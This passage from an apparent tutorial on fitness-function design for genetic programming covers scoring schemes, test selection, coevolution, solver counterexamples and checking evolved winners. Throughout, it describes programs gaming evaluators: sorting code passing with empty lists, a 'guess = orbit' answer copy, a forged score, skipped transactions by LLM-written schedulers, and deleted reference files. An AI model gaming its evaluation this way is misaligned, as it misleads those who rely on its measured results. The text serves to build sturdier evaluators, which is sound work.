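| Cruising | 0.9 | 0.576 | 1.42 |

With the product, a robot that stands still gets the lowest possible score, so the clumsy robot beats it and can have descendants. With the sum, the clumsy robot loses to it. Multiplying the motion term in the sum by more than 1.5 would fix that, but if the multiplier is more than about 6, a robot that pushes against the wall at full speed for the whole trial wins instead. The product gives that robot zero and has no weights to adjust.

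The exact form of each factor still matters. The square root penalizes slight turns heavily, so a Δv of 0.04 lowers the cruising robot's score by 20%. Nelson and colleagues describe a version by Lund and Miglino that squares the difference instead, which would reduce this penalty to less than 1%.

Floreano and Mondada tested their score on a real robot, 55 mm wide, in a narrow corridor that formed a loop. They evolved the connection strengths of the small neural network that controlled it. Each generation had 80 controllers, and each drove the robot for 24 seconds. In the first generations, the best controllers moved the robot straight ahead at only about 2 mm per second, while most of the others turned it on the spot. By about generation 50, the best completed whole laps without touching a wall.

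After that only their speed increased, and it peaked at 48 mm per second although the robot could reach 80. The robot read its sensors only every 300 milliseconds, so it would have hit walls if it had gone faster. The experiment shows that the product can lead a search from creeping to competent driving, but Floreano and Mondada did not test a sum, so we don't know whether one would have failed.

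Scores computed as sums have also worked. Nordin and Banzhaf report that their evolved program still avoided obstacles after they moved the robot to a completely different environment. According to Nelson and colleagues, a later experiment with a similar score produced useful controllers in 82 of 100 simulated runs. Pilat and Oppacher chose their weights by trial and error, and some of their robots steered around obstacles while others drove blindly, circled or bounced off walls.

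A formula that gives inaction a perfect score doesn't always produce inactive programs. In their survey, Nelson and colleagues describe a score by Ziegler and Banzhaf that penalises only the difference between the wheel speeds. A parked robot would receive no penalty, yet the search produced working controllers within 160 generations. Nelson and colleagues condense the formulas they report, so the original score may have included something more.

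Floreano and Mondada's product can also reward useless behavior. If one wheel of the cruising robot always turns slightly faster than the other, the robot drives in a circle forever and still scores 0.576. The narrow corridor left no room for this, so driving fast and straight there meant covering ground, but a large hall would allow it. Spinning may also score a little. If V ignores the direction in which the wheels turn, a robot spinning in the open at 44% of full speed scores about 0.15.

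Gomi and Ide scored a walking robot by multiplying factors together. As Nelson and colleagues summarise it, the factors rewarded leg movements and balance, and penalised overloaded motors and a dragging belly. The search found efficient gaits within 50 generations. A motionless robot scores zero because it makes no leg movements, but marching on the spot could score as well as walking.

The same idea applies to programs that skip work. Multiplying a schedule's score by the share of transactions it includes would reduce the three-transaction schedule's score from 21,277 to 213. The schedule that left out about 45 of 300 transactions would fall from 4,973 to about 4,227, below the best complete schedule's 4,386. Because that margin is narrow, giving every incomplete schedule a score of zero would be safer.

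Such a strict rule is practical when complete answers are easy to produce, as they seem to be for a language model writing schedulers. It is much riskier when the programs are random. If each of three factors is above zero in only one random program in ten, and the factors are independent, only one program in 1,000 scores above zero. A population of 500 would then have a 39% chance of containing at least one such program.

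In *Outlining a Practitioner's Guide to Fitness Function Design*, Wilkerson and Tauritz (2010) warn that a pass-or-fail requirement turns evolution into something close to random search. They recommend making each requirement graded, for example by measuring how close a list is to being sorted.

### Scores that put constant answers at the floor

For classifiers, the remedy is to score each class separately. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the positives that a program finds, and the negatives that it correctly leaves alone. Here are the four classifiers from the earlier example, with 50 patients among 1,000 people:

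| Program | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | 95% | 50% |
| Flags 100 people at random | 86% | 50% |
| Finds 40 patients, with 60 false alarms | 93% | 87% |
| Finds 40 patients, with 30 false alarms | 96% | 88% |

A program that flags people without regard to illness scores 50% on average, however many it flags. If it flags a share q of each group, it is right about q of the patients and 1 − q of the healthy people, and those two shares average one half. Flagging at random therefore no longer scores below flagging nobody, and a program scores higher as soon as its flags are slightly better than chance.

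This argument is arithmetic, so it holds for any data, but it guarantees only that constant programs lose their advantage. A program can still score below 50% by flagging the wrong people more often than the right ones. Some useless programs will also score above 50% by luck. Among 500 programs that each flag a tenth of the people at random, the best would reach about 57%.

Balanced accuracy can also favor programs that flag too many people. With 19 healthy people for every patient, finding one more patient is worth 19 false alarms. A program that flags 500 people, including all 50 patients, scores 76%, although 90% of its flags are wrong. A program that finds 25 patients with no false alarms scores 75%. Whether the first program is better depends on how bad a false alarm is, and whoever chooses the score should decide that first.

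In regression, ordinary error favours a constant over a formula that has the right shape at the wrong height. Linear scaling, which Maarten Keijzer introduced in 2003, corrects the height and slope before measuring the error. For each program f, the evaluator finds the numbers a and b for which a + b × f(x) fits the right answers t best:

b = Cov(f, t) / Var(f), and a = mean of t − b × mean of f

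The mean squared error that remains is Var(t) × (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the program's outputs and the right answers. The outputs of a constant program do not vary, so the evaluator sets b to 0 and the error is Var(t), the largest possible. On the 21 cases of the small task, where the target is x² + x + 1, scaling changes the ranking:

| Program | Mean squared error | Error after scaling |
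|---|---|---|
| x + 1 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| x² + 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1, whatever the input | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 2, whatever the input | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| x | 1.97 | 0.11 |

The program x moves from last place to a tie for first, and both constant programs are last. The search now only has to find the right shape. The person must keep a and b with the winning program, because its output may be wildly wrong without them.

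Scaling can give a good score to a program that is constant on all the cases but one. With protected division, for example, the program (x − x) / (x − 1) gives 1 at x = 1 and 0 everywhere else. After scaling, it gives the exact answer at x = 1 and the average of the other answers at the remaining 20 points. Its error is 0.34, lower than that of x² + 1, although its output does not follow the curve.

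Keijzer combined linear scaling with a check that would catch this program. The check uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of values each part of a formula can take, and it rejects any formula that might divide by zero within the input range. He reported much better predictions on 15 test problems when he used both, so the improvement can't be attributed to scaling alone.

### Several objectives at once

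Many tasks have conflicting aims, and the simplest score is a weighted sum of them. Wilkerson and Tauritz warn that the weights are hard to choose and that a program may raise one part of the sum at the expense of the whole, as one of their own examples shows.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Wilkerson and Tauritz suggest adding a score for the cities visited to a score for shortness, with both on the same scale, such as 0 to 100. With ten cities, one simple version gives 10 points for each city visited plus 100 divided by the number of steps:

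| Cities visited, one step each | Points for visits | Points for shortness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| 3 | 30 | 33 | 63 |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 110 |

A route that never leaves its first city ties with the complete tour, and the routes in between score less. Multiplying the two parts would not help, since the product is 1,000 for every route. With a product, a do-nothing program loses only if doing nothing makes one factor zero, or if the other factors can't grow enough to compensate.

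Pareto selection keeps the objectives separate. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, and selection favours programs that no other program dominates. Suppose the collecting robot's objectives are to collect more items and have fewer collisions. A robot that stands still collects no items and has no collisions, while a clumsy one collects 0.2 items and has two collisions. Neither dominates the other, so the clumsy robot can survive and improve.

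However, the motionless robot also survives unless another robot collects something without any collisions. The same happens if the three factors of Floreano and Mondada's score become separate objectives. A robot standing still in the open scores 0 for speed but 1 for the other two factors, so the cruising robot, which scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, does not dominate it. Pareto selection can therefore stop null programs from eliminating active ones, but the person may have to discard null programs from the final set.

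Barlow and colleagues used genetic programming with several objectives to evolve a controller that flies an aircraft to a radio beacon and circles it. According to Nelson and colleagues, the four objectives were to approach the beacon, stay close once in range, fly level while out of range, and avoid sharp turns. An aircraft that flies straight and level away from the beacon scores perfectly on the last three, including staying close, because that objective penalizes distance only within range.

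The researchers selected only for approaching the beacon during the first 200 generations, then used all four objectives for another 400. Controllers that could approach the beacon therefore evolved before the other objectives could favour flying away. A ground robot running an evolved controller found and circled a sound beacon. The experiment supports combining this first stage with Pareto selection, but it does not show how Pareto selection would have performed alone.

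Program size is a common second objective. The table applies parsimony pressure, the size penalty described earlier, to three invented classifiers by subtracting c points per node from balanced accuracy:

| Program | Balanced accuracy | c = 0.5 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node, always "no" | 50 | 49.5 | 49 | 48 |
| 9 nodes | 62 | 57.5 | 53 | 44 |
| 31 nodes | 85 | 69.5 | 54 | 23 |

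At c = 2, the constant program wins. The 31-node program gains 35 points with 30 extra nodes, so it beats the constant only if c is below about 1.17. Its ancestors may beat the constant only at an even smaller c. If one of them has seven nodes and scores 53, its six extra nodes have gained three points, so it loses to the constant at any c above 0.5. A penalty at which the 31-node program easily beats the constant can therefore prevent the search from reaching that program.

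Pareto selection doesn't remove this danger. Nothing is smaller than a one-node program, so only another one-node program can dominate it. Using size only to break ties is safer, because small size then can't make up for a worse score. The smallest program still wins when every score is zero.

Matellán and colleagues divided a score much like Floreano and Mondada's by the number of rules in the controller. Nelson and colleagues report that Matellán's search found successful controllers by generation 60. A motionless robot still scores zero, however few rules it has. But dividing by the number of rules can favour a poor but active controller over a better one with more rules. If the cruising robot had six rules, its score would fall from 0.576 to 0.096, below that of a one-rule robot that scores 0.1.

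### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection chooses each parent by comparing programs on one fitness case at a time instead of by total score. For each choice, the computer puts the cases in a new random order and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the programs with the best result on the first case, then the best of those on the second, and so on. It stops when one program is left, or picks at random from those that remain after the last case.

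Suppose there are three cases and four programs, with these errors:

| Program | Case A | Case B | Case C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| R | 5 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

If the random order is B, C, A, then case B eliminates every program except Q. Whichever case comes first, the program that solves it becomes the parent, so P, Q and R each have a one-third chance and the constant has none. If the total decided tournaments of two instead, the constant would win 7/16 of the time. Lexicase keeps programs that each solve part of the problem, and crossover may combine them.

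The same system solved more of Helmuth and Spector's 2015 programming exercises with lexicase selection than with tournament selection. The exercises suit lexicase because they have many test cases and a correct program must pass them all. The comparison counted only solved problems, so it doesn't show whether lexicase did better because it removed constant programs.

Lexicase selection doesn't always eliminate constant programs. Suppose a population contains only a classifier that always answers "no" and one that finds 40 of the 50 patients but raises 60 false alarms. They differ on 100 cases, and whichever of these comes first decides which classifier becomes the parent. The useful classifier is right on 40 of them, so it is chosen 40% of the time and the constant 60%. Selection by accuracy would always choose the constant.

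The small regression task shows another problem. Suppose the population is x + 1, x² + 1 and the constant 1. The constant is closer to the target than x + 1 at the five points below −0.5, and x + 1 is closer at 14 others, so lexicase selects the constant 26% of the time. It never selects x² + 1, which is no closer than x + 1 at any point, even though the sample run found the answer by crossing x + 1 with x² + 1.

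A variant called epsilon-lexicase keeps every program whose error is close to the best. This suits numerical errors better, because a tiny difference on one case no longer eliminates a program.

Lexicase also needs different programs to do well on different cases. The ant trail has only one case, so lexicase would always select the highest scorer. For the collecting robot, each trial could be a case. A robot that collects something without hitting a wall in one trial would win whenever that trial came first. But if every active robot scores below zero in every trial, the motionless robot wins whatever the order.

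### Rewards for intermediate steps

One answer to the bootstrap problem is to reward steps towards the task. Nelson and colleagues describe an experiment by Harvey and colleagues in which a robot with a camera had to approach a triangle and avoid a rectangle. The score first rewarded moving away from the opposite wall, then approaching a single target, and finally approaching the triangle while avoiding the rectangle. After 20 generations with each score, the search produced controllers that chose the right shape.

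Each step needs a measure that rises only with progress. If the collecting robot earns 0.1 points for every move that brings it closer to an item, it can score by moving back and forth in front of one. Fifty approaches in 100 moves earn it 5 points, as much as collecting five items. Subtracting 0.1 points for every move away fixes this, because each approach and retreat then adds up to zero.

Hoffmann and Pfister's score for a robot that had to reach a goal without collisions has a less obvious loophole. Nelson and colleagues restate it as two cases:

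- after a collision, the score is the time of the collision divided by the time limit;
- without a collision, it is 1 − d/d₀, where d₀ is the starting distance to the goal and d is the distance at the end.

A robot that stands still scores zero, the lowest possible score. But a robot that wanders about and hits a wall when 99% of the time has passed scores 0.99, while one that safely covers half the distance scores 0.5. Partial credit for surviving longer is reasonable when comparing two robots that crash, but here it is far too high relative to the credit for progress. The search still found, within 30 generations, controllers that reached the goal, so a search won't necessarily exploit a loophole in the formula on every run.

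Filliat and colleagues rewarded a six-legged robot for the distance it travelled and for activating its legs. Rewarding leg activity can help a robot that hasn't yet learned to walk, but a robot could earn that reward by waving its legs without going anywhere. They used this score only for the first stage, then rewarded the distance covered before a collision.

Nelson and colleagues object to staged rewards mainly because the designer chooses the intermediate steps as well as the goal. The search may then only refine a solution the designer already had in mind, and for a difficult task nobody may know the right stages. Rewarding a robot for getting closer to a light can also mislead the search, because walls may force the robot to move away from the light to reach it. Nelson and colleagues suggest using partial rewards until some robots can perform the whole task badly, then having robots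 from the same population compete directly and scoring only whether they complete the task.

### Rewards for novelty

Novelty search rewards programs for behaving differently from the others, regardless of their progress. The person running the search chooses how to describe behaviour, such as by where a robot finishes. A program's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and that of its nearest neighbours, perhaps 15, among the current programs and an archive of earlier ones.

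This makes it hard for inaction to spread. The first robot that stands still may be novel, but once enough others finish in the same place, its distance to each of its nearest neighbours is zero. Clumsy robots finish in many different places, so they keep having descendants even if they hit walls on the way.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley demonstrated novelty search on mazes in which a dead end lies close to the goal. Rewarding closeness to the goal usually trapped the search in the dead end, while novelty search usually found the way out. The 2013 study of robot groups in which 10 of 30 runs never got far also tried novelty search, which was better at getting evolution started and did not get trapped in the same way. In symbolic regression, novelty search has done worse than average on easy problems and very well on hard ones.

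Rewarding novelty can also reward programs that make no progress. In an open space, a robot can always finish somewhere new without doing anything useful. If a formula's behaviour is its list of outputs, always returning 2,000 is very different from always returning 1,000, so the search can keep finding "new" constants that are further and further from the right answers. A program that uses random numbers may look new every time it runs.

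Limiting the range of behaviours that count can prevent constants from growing endlessly, but whoever sets the limits then has to know which differences matter. Novelty can also be combined with an ordinary score, which worked better than novelty search alone in the 2013 study.

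## How should the tests be chosen and the winner checked?

The easiest check comes before the search starts. The person running the search uses the evaluator to score a program that does nothing, one that always returns the same value, one that returns its input unchanged, and a few hundred random programs. If any of them does well, the tests are too weak.

### Scoring useless programs first

Suppose we want a program that sorts a list, and the test inputs are [3,1,2], [5,4], [1,2,3] and [2,2,1]. The evaluator could check that the output is in order, that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, or both. The table shows how many of the four tests each program passes.

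| Program | In order | Same numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always returns an empty list | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Always returns [1,2,3] | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Returns its input | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sorts, but drops repeated numbers | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If the tests check only the order, a program that returns an empty list gets full marks, which is the flaw described in the GenProg anecdote from Lehman and colleagues. Checking only the numbers gives full marks to a program that leaves the list unchanged. When the tests check both, only the correct sort passes all four.

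The program that always returns [1,2,3] still passes two tests, because [3,1,2] and [1,2,3] have the same right answer. If the person replaces the input [1,2,3] with [4,7,9], that program passes only one. Inputs should vary so that few share an answer. Few should already be sorted, because a program that returns its input unchanged is right on sorted inputs and no others. Five different numbers in random order are already sorted one time in 120.

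Scoring random programs can reveal weaknesses in the tests that the person didn't think of. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one program of any given kind that makes up 1% of the program space. Scoring the sample takes about 1% as many evaluations as a run of 50 generations with 500 programs each. It also shows whether the scores differ at all. If every random program scores zero, the person needs easier tests or partial credit before the search can start.

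This check complements AlphaEvolve's critic, which looks for known loopholes in a set-up. Both are likely to miss loopholes that only an elaborate program can exploit.

### Fresh random inputs

Drawing new inputs in every generation prevents programs from fitting one fixed set of tests. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs that find the position of a given number in an array (a numbered row of values). The researchers wrote a loop by hand and evolved the instructions inside it. For sorted arrays of n numbers, they allowed only about log₂ n passes through the loop, so a program could not check every position.

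They also made every number in a sorted array larger than any position in it. Otherwise, in an array holding 0, 1, 2 and 3 in order, each number would equal its position, and a program could return the number it was looking for and always be right.

Each generation used one new sorted array of every length from 2 to 100, and each program searched for every number in every array, for a total of 5,049 searches per program. Doubling the maximum length would roughly quadruple that. With shorter arrays, the evolved programs did not generalize.

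The researchers then tested the best program from each of 50 runs on random arrays of up to 5,000 numbers. In 35 runs it made no errors. In another seven it failed on just one number, usually the first or last in the array, and was right in 99.96% of searches. A hundred searches drawn at random from that test would have only a 4% chance of exposing such a flaw. In an array of two numbers, half of all searches would expose a failure on the first number. The tests should therefore deliberately include short inputs, first and last positions, repeated values and empty inputs, as well as random ones.

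Fresh inputs also make scores noisy. Suppose a constant program is right on half of all inputs and a better program on 60%, and each gets nine random tests of its own. The constant program scores higher 25% of the time and ties 17% of the time. With 100 tests each, it scores higher about 7% of the time. Halving the noise takes four times as many tests. Giving all programs in a generation the same tests, as Wolfson and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer, but a program can still do well because the tests happen to suit it.

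Luck matters most when choosing the winner. Among 500 programs that are each right half the time, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes all nine of its tests. Scoring the leading programs again on many new inputs removes most of those that passed by luck.

Drawing a new subset of a fixed collection of tests in each generation takes less computation. *A Performance Analysis of Lexicase-Based and Traditional Selection Methods in GP* (2024) explains that using a random tenth of the tests lets the search run ten times longer for the same number of evaluations. But a program that fails only one of 100 tests will get a perfect score in about nine generations out of ten, so the system should run all the tests before it accepts a winner.

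*Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) describes two older schemes. One keeps the same subset of tests for the whole run, which saves just as much time but never runs programs on the other tests. The other favors hard tests and tests that have not been used for many generations. In *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023), genetic programming could solve more programming exercises when the tests were chosen to differ as much as possible from one another than when they were chosen at random.

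### Held-out tests

Held-out tests give an unbiased estimate only if they have no influence on which program wins. If a wrong program has a 5% chance of passing them by luck, someone who tries 20 wrong programs has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Repeatedly adjusting the fitness function until a winner passes creates the same problem, so each new round of adjustments needs new held-out tests.

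Helmuth and Spector's benchmark of programming exercises specifies how to build the tests for the search and the held-out tests so that both include the necessary edge cases. Even so, *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviewed 54 papers that used the benchmark and found that some did not explain whether their success rates came from held-out tests.

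The same review reports that winners often fail on new inputs when the output has few possible values, such as true or false. A wrong program has a good chance of passing any one such test, so these tasks need more tests. The problem is worst with lexicase selection. Sobania and colleagues suggest that selecting by total score makes it harder to fit individual tests because the total does not show which ones a program passed. Lexicase still found the most successful programs on average, so they recommend improving it rather than abandoning it.

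If a program passes all n random held-out tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs. At that confidence, showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests, and showing that it is below 0.04% takes about 7,500. This applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests.

### Tests that evolve

Random tests can become too easy as the programs improve. One remedy, called coevolution, is to evolve the tests as well and reward them for making programs fail.

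Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, applied co-evolution to sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the numbers in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The shortest known network for 16 numbers had 60 steps.

A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every other list, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to prove a 16-number network correct. A network with no steps passes only 17 of them, the lists that are already sorted. But Hillis had 65,536 networks, and running every test on every network would have taken 4.3 billion trials per generation.

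He first evolved networks without evolving the tests. After a few generations, almost all the viable networks passed most of the tests, so the scores no longer separated them well. The population also got stuck on a few imperfect designs. The best network had 65 steps.

Hillis then added a second population, whose members were groups of 10 to 20 tests. Each group tested the network at the same place on a grid and scored a point for every test the network failed. Each generation took only about a million trials. When a flaw became common among the networks, tests that exposed it multiplied, and networks with that flaw lost their advantage. The best network produced this way had 61 steps.

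Hillis reports that evolving the tests produced consistently better and faster results, but he describes only the best network from each method, not the number of runs or how much the results varied. He also started every network with a pattern of 32 steps shared by most of the best known designs, so the search did not begin from scratch.

Pagie and Mitchell give stronger evidence in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, with 100 runs of each method. They evolved rules for a row of 149 cells, each holding 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and the values of its three nearest neighbours on each side. The row should end up all ones if it started with more ones than zeros, and all zeros otherwise.

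A rule that always produces all ones is right about half the time, so 50% is the baseline for a useless rule. Slightly better rules look for a long block of ones, or of zeros, and spread it across the whole row. They are right 55% to 72% of the time. Pagie and Mitchell counted the runs that found a more sophisticated type of rule:

| Tests | Runs that found such a rule | Average accuracy of the best ones |
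|---|---|---|
| New random rows in every generation | 2 of 100 | – |
| Evolved rows | 86 of 100 | 76% |
| Random rows with an evolved share of ones | 23 of 100 | 80% |

Testing with random rows and with evolved rows took the same amount of computation, because each rule faced nine tests per generation in both cases. The block-spreading rules failed on the evolved rows because these had a long block of ones in a row of mostly zeros, or the reverse. Random rows rarely contain such blocks.

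However, the random tests in this experiment were mostly easy. Every share of ones was equally likely, so most rows had a clear majority, but Pagie and Mitchell measured accuracy on rows close to an even split. Evolving only the share of ones raised successful runs from two to 23, which suggests that better random tests would have narrowed the gap. The rules that evolved against these less specialized tests were also more accurate on average, perhaps because they had not adapted to particular traps.

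Coevolution can also cycle. On this task, tests with mostly ones favour the rule that always answers "ones". That rule fails tests with mostly zeros, so those tests multiply and the rule that always answers "zeros" takes over, until tests with mostly ones return. Both populations keep changing, but each winning program still gives the same answer to every test. Scores on the current tests can't reveal this cycle, so measuring progress also requires a fixed set of tests.

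Pagie and Mitchell reduced this problem by placing both populations on a grid, where different rules can survive in different areas. They also gave a test more credit for defeating a rule if the test's row had a clear majority, which discouraged tests with nearly tied rows. Their runs still cycled at first.

The tests can also become so hard that every program fails them all, which stalls selection. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the tests less aggressive, and its experiments with sorting networks suggest that this can help.

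### Specifications and counterexamples

Wolfson and colleagues quote Kinnear's point that testing cannot establish that a program works on infinitely many inputs. For some programs, a solver can settle the question. A person writes a specification, which states precisely what the output must satisfy, and the solver either finds an input that breaks it, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists.

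In *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, Katz and Peled (2014) added the solver's counterexamples to the tests for later programs. These tests are faster to run than the solver, and a program gets partial credit for passing some of them, so the search can improve programs gradually. A program wins only when the solver proves it correct.

One of their tasks was to average two whole numbers, rounding down, without overflow. The table shows three programs from the search, with inputs chosen here for illustration. In this example, the computer can store only numbers from 0 to 255.

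| Program | Average of 200 and 100 | Average of 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the numbers, then halves the sum | 22 | 4 |
| Halves each number, then adds | 150 | 3 |
| (x AND y) + half of (x XOR y) | 150 | 4 |

In the first program, 200 + 100 rolls over to 44, and half of that is 22. The solver found a counterexample with large inputs. The next program loses a half from each odd number, so it is wrong when both are odd. The solver found a counterexample there too. The last program works on binary digits. AND keeps the digits that are 1 in both numbers, and XOR keeps those that are 1 in only one. Since x + y = 2 × (x AND y) + (x XOR y), halving the right-hand side gives the average without storing the full sum. The solver proved this program correct.

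A few random tests would also have caught the two wrong programs, since about half of all pairs overflow and both numbers are odd in a quarter of them. The solver is more valuable when failures are rare. In another of Katz and Peled's tasks, the output had to be 0 exactly when the input was one less than a power of two, such as 7 or 15. Only 33 of the roughly 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers qualify. A program that always returns 1 would almost certainly pass a thousand random tests, but a solver would find a counterexample. The search found a correct two-line program within seconds.

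A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a solver can prove that a program that always returns an empty list is correct for every input. Katz and Peled worked on mutual exclusion, where two processes must never use a shared resource at the same time. A program that never lets either process use the resource satisfies that rule. Their specification therefore also required that a process can use the resource when the other isn't trying to, and that the processes never block each other forever.

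When using the solver, Katz and Peled allowed only programs without loops that work on fixed-width numbers, though they say the width could be as much as 128 bits. For systems that may have any number of processes, they could check only particular cases, and they treated success on many of them as strong evidence that a program was correct. They also used evolution to search for these cases, and found an arrangement of processes that exposed an error in a published communication protocol. They then evolved a correction.

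Other researchers have used similar loops. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) describes a method that evolves controllers and refines them using counterexamples from a solver. The system in *Second-Order Propositional Satisfiability* (2014) runs genetic programming alongside an exhaustive search that starts with the shortest programs.

### Keeping programs away from the score

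Even good tests are useless if a program can read the answers or change its own score. For example, the forum post *Automatic programming, an example* describes evolving code to calculate each planet's orbital period from its smallest and largest distances from the Sun. The variable `guess` held the program's answer, `orbit` the right answer, and `bad` the error that the search tried to reduce.

The author reserved `orbit` and `bad`, so the evolving code could not use either. If it could use `orbit`, the author says, the program `guess = orbit` would soon appear and copy the right answer. If it could use `bad`, the line `bad = -1000000` could give a program an unbeatable score. The evolving code also could not edit the section that calculated the error. That section computed `bad` again after the evolved code had run, so it would have overwritten a false score even without the restriction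 on `bad`.

Leftover values can also be a problem, because a value from the last error calculation could reveal something about the right answer. In a later version, the author reset a temporary variable to zero before the evolved code ran. Otherwise, the search would have used whatever value was left in it.

For ordinary software, it is safest to run each candidate as a separate process that receives only the input and cannot access the evaluator's files. The evaluator should start every test from a clean state and count a missing output as a failure. If a reference file is missing, the evaluator should stop the whole run, which would have exposed the program that deleted the answers. It should accept output only as plain text or numbers, since a program can build an object that gives a false length.

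### Examining the winner

A sudden jump in the best score is a good reason to pause a run and read the code, but it doesn't prove something is wrong. Wolfson and colleagues got a perfect program in the first random population in three of their 50 runs on unsorted arrays, where checking every position was allowed. The loop they had written by hand made the task easy. In all 46 runs that produced a perfect score, the winner also passed tests on arrays of up to 500 numbers.

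A winning program much shorter than any solution a person can think of is also worth inspecting. It may just return a constant or copy the answer, as in `guess = orbit`. A quick test is to change each input in turn and see whether the output ever changes. If an input that should matter has no effect, either the program is wrong or the tests never required that input.

Simplifying a long program makes it easier to judge. Wolfson and colleagues reduced one evolved program by hand from 50 nodes to 14 and recognised it as binary search, the standard method of finding a number in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the part that could contain it.

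Simplification can also make a program work on more inputs. Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, measured this on about 900 evolved programs that had passed every test used in the search. Their method removes random pieces of a program and keeps each removal only if the results on those tests stay the same. They simplified each program 100 times with each of five versions of the method.

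| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass all held-out tests | 65% | 76% |

Simplifying a program that had failed held-out tests produced one that passed them all about a third of the time, while simplifying a good program broke it just over 1% of the time. Most programs shrank to half their size or less, and the failing programs that became very small were the most likely to be repaired. The five versions did not differ significantly. Each simplification took 10,000 steps, which required as many evaluations as ten generations of 1,000 programs.

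Simplification helps by removing code that handles particular tests instead of the general task, but it can also remove code that matters only for inputs the tests leave out. If no test for a sorting program includes repeated numbers, simplification may delete the code that handles them. One program for a text-processing exercise passed the held-out tests before simplification, but only 37 of the 100 copies simplified with one version of the method did.

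Helmuth and colleagues recommend always simplifying the winner when it is written in Push, the only language they studied. Push programs still run after almost any piece is removed. The advice may not apply to other systems, since Smith and colleagues found no measurable benefit from removing unneeded edits from GenProg's patches. In either system, the simplified program should be run on the held-out tests again.

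Readers of the forum post also simplified its winning program and found that, without two odd operations on binary digits, it was a rough version of Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its average distance from the Sun. The author reported errors of at most 1.08% for the nine bodies used in the search and 1.05% to 3.19% for seven held-out asteroids and comets. One reader pointed out that none of the held-out bodies was close to the Sun, where the odd operations have the largest effect, so these tests could not show whether those operations did any harm.

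The same reader could not reproduce the reported errors with an ordinary compiler. Working through the posted code by hand in whole-number arithmetic gives 358 days for Earth, an error of 1.9%, while the author reported 0.27%. Keeping the decimals of the square root gives 366 days, which matches the reported error. Such a difference is easy to miss when the same software both evolves and scores the programs. A second evaluator can reveal it, preferably one written by someone else from a description of the goal, without copying the first one's code. But if both writers misunderstand the goal in the same way, the two evaluators will give the same wrong answer.

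Repeating the run with different random numbers shows how much of the result was luck. It doesn't reveal a flaw in the evaluator, because every run may find the same loophole. But comparing the winners' outputs on thousands of new inputs can expose errors, even when all the winners have perfect scores and nobody knows the right answers. If a task has only one right answer and two winners disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, and that input makes a good new test.
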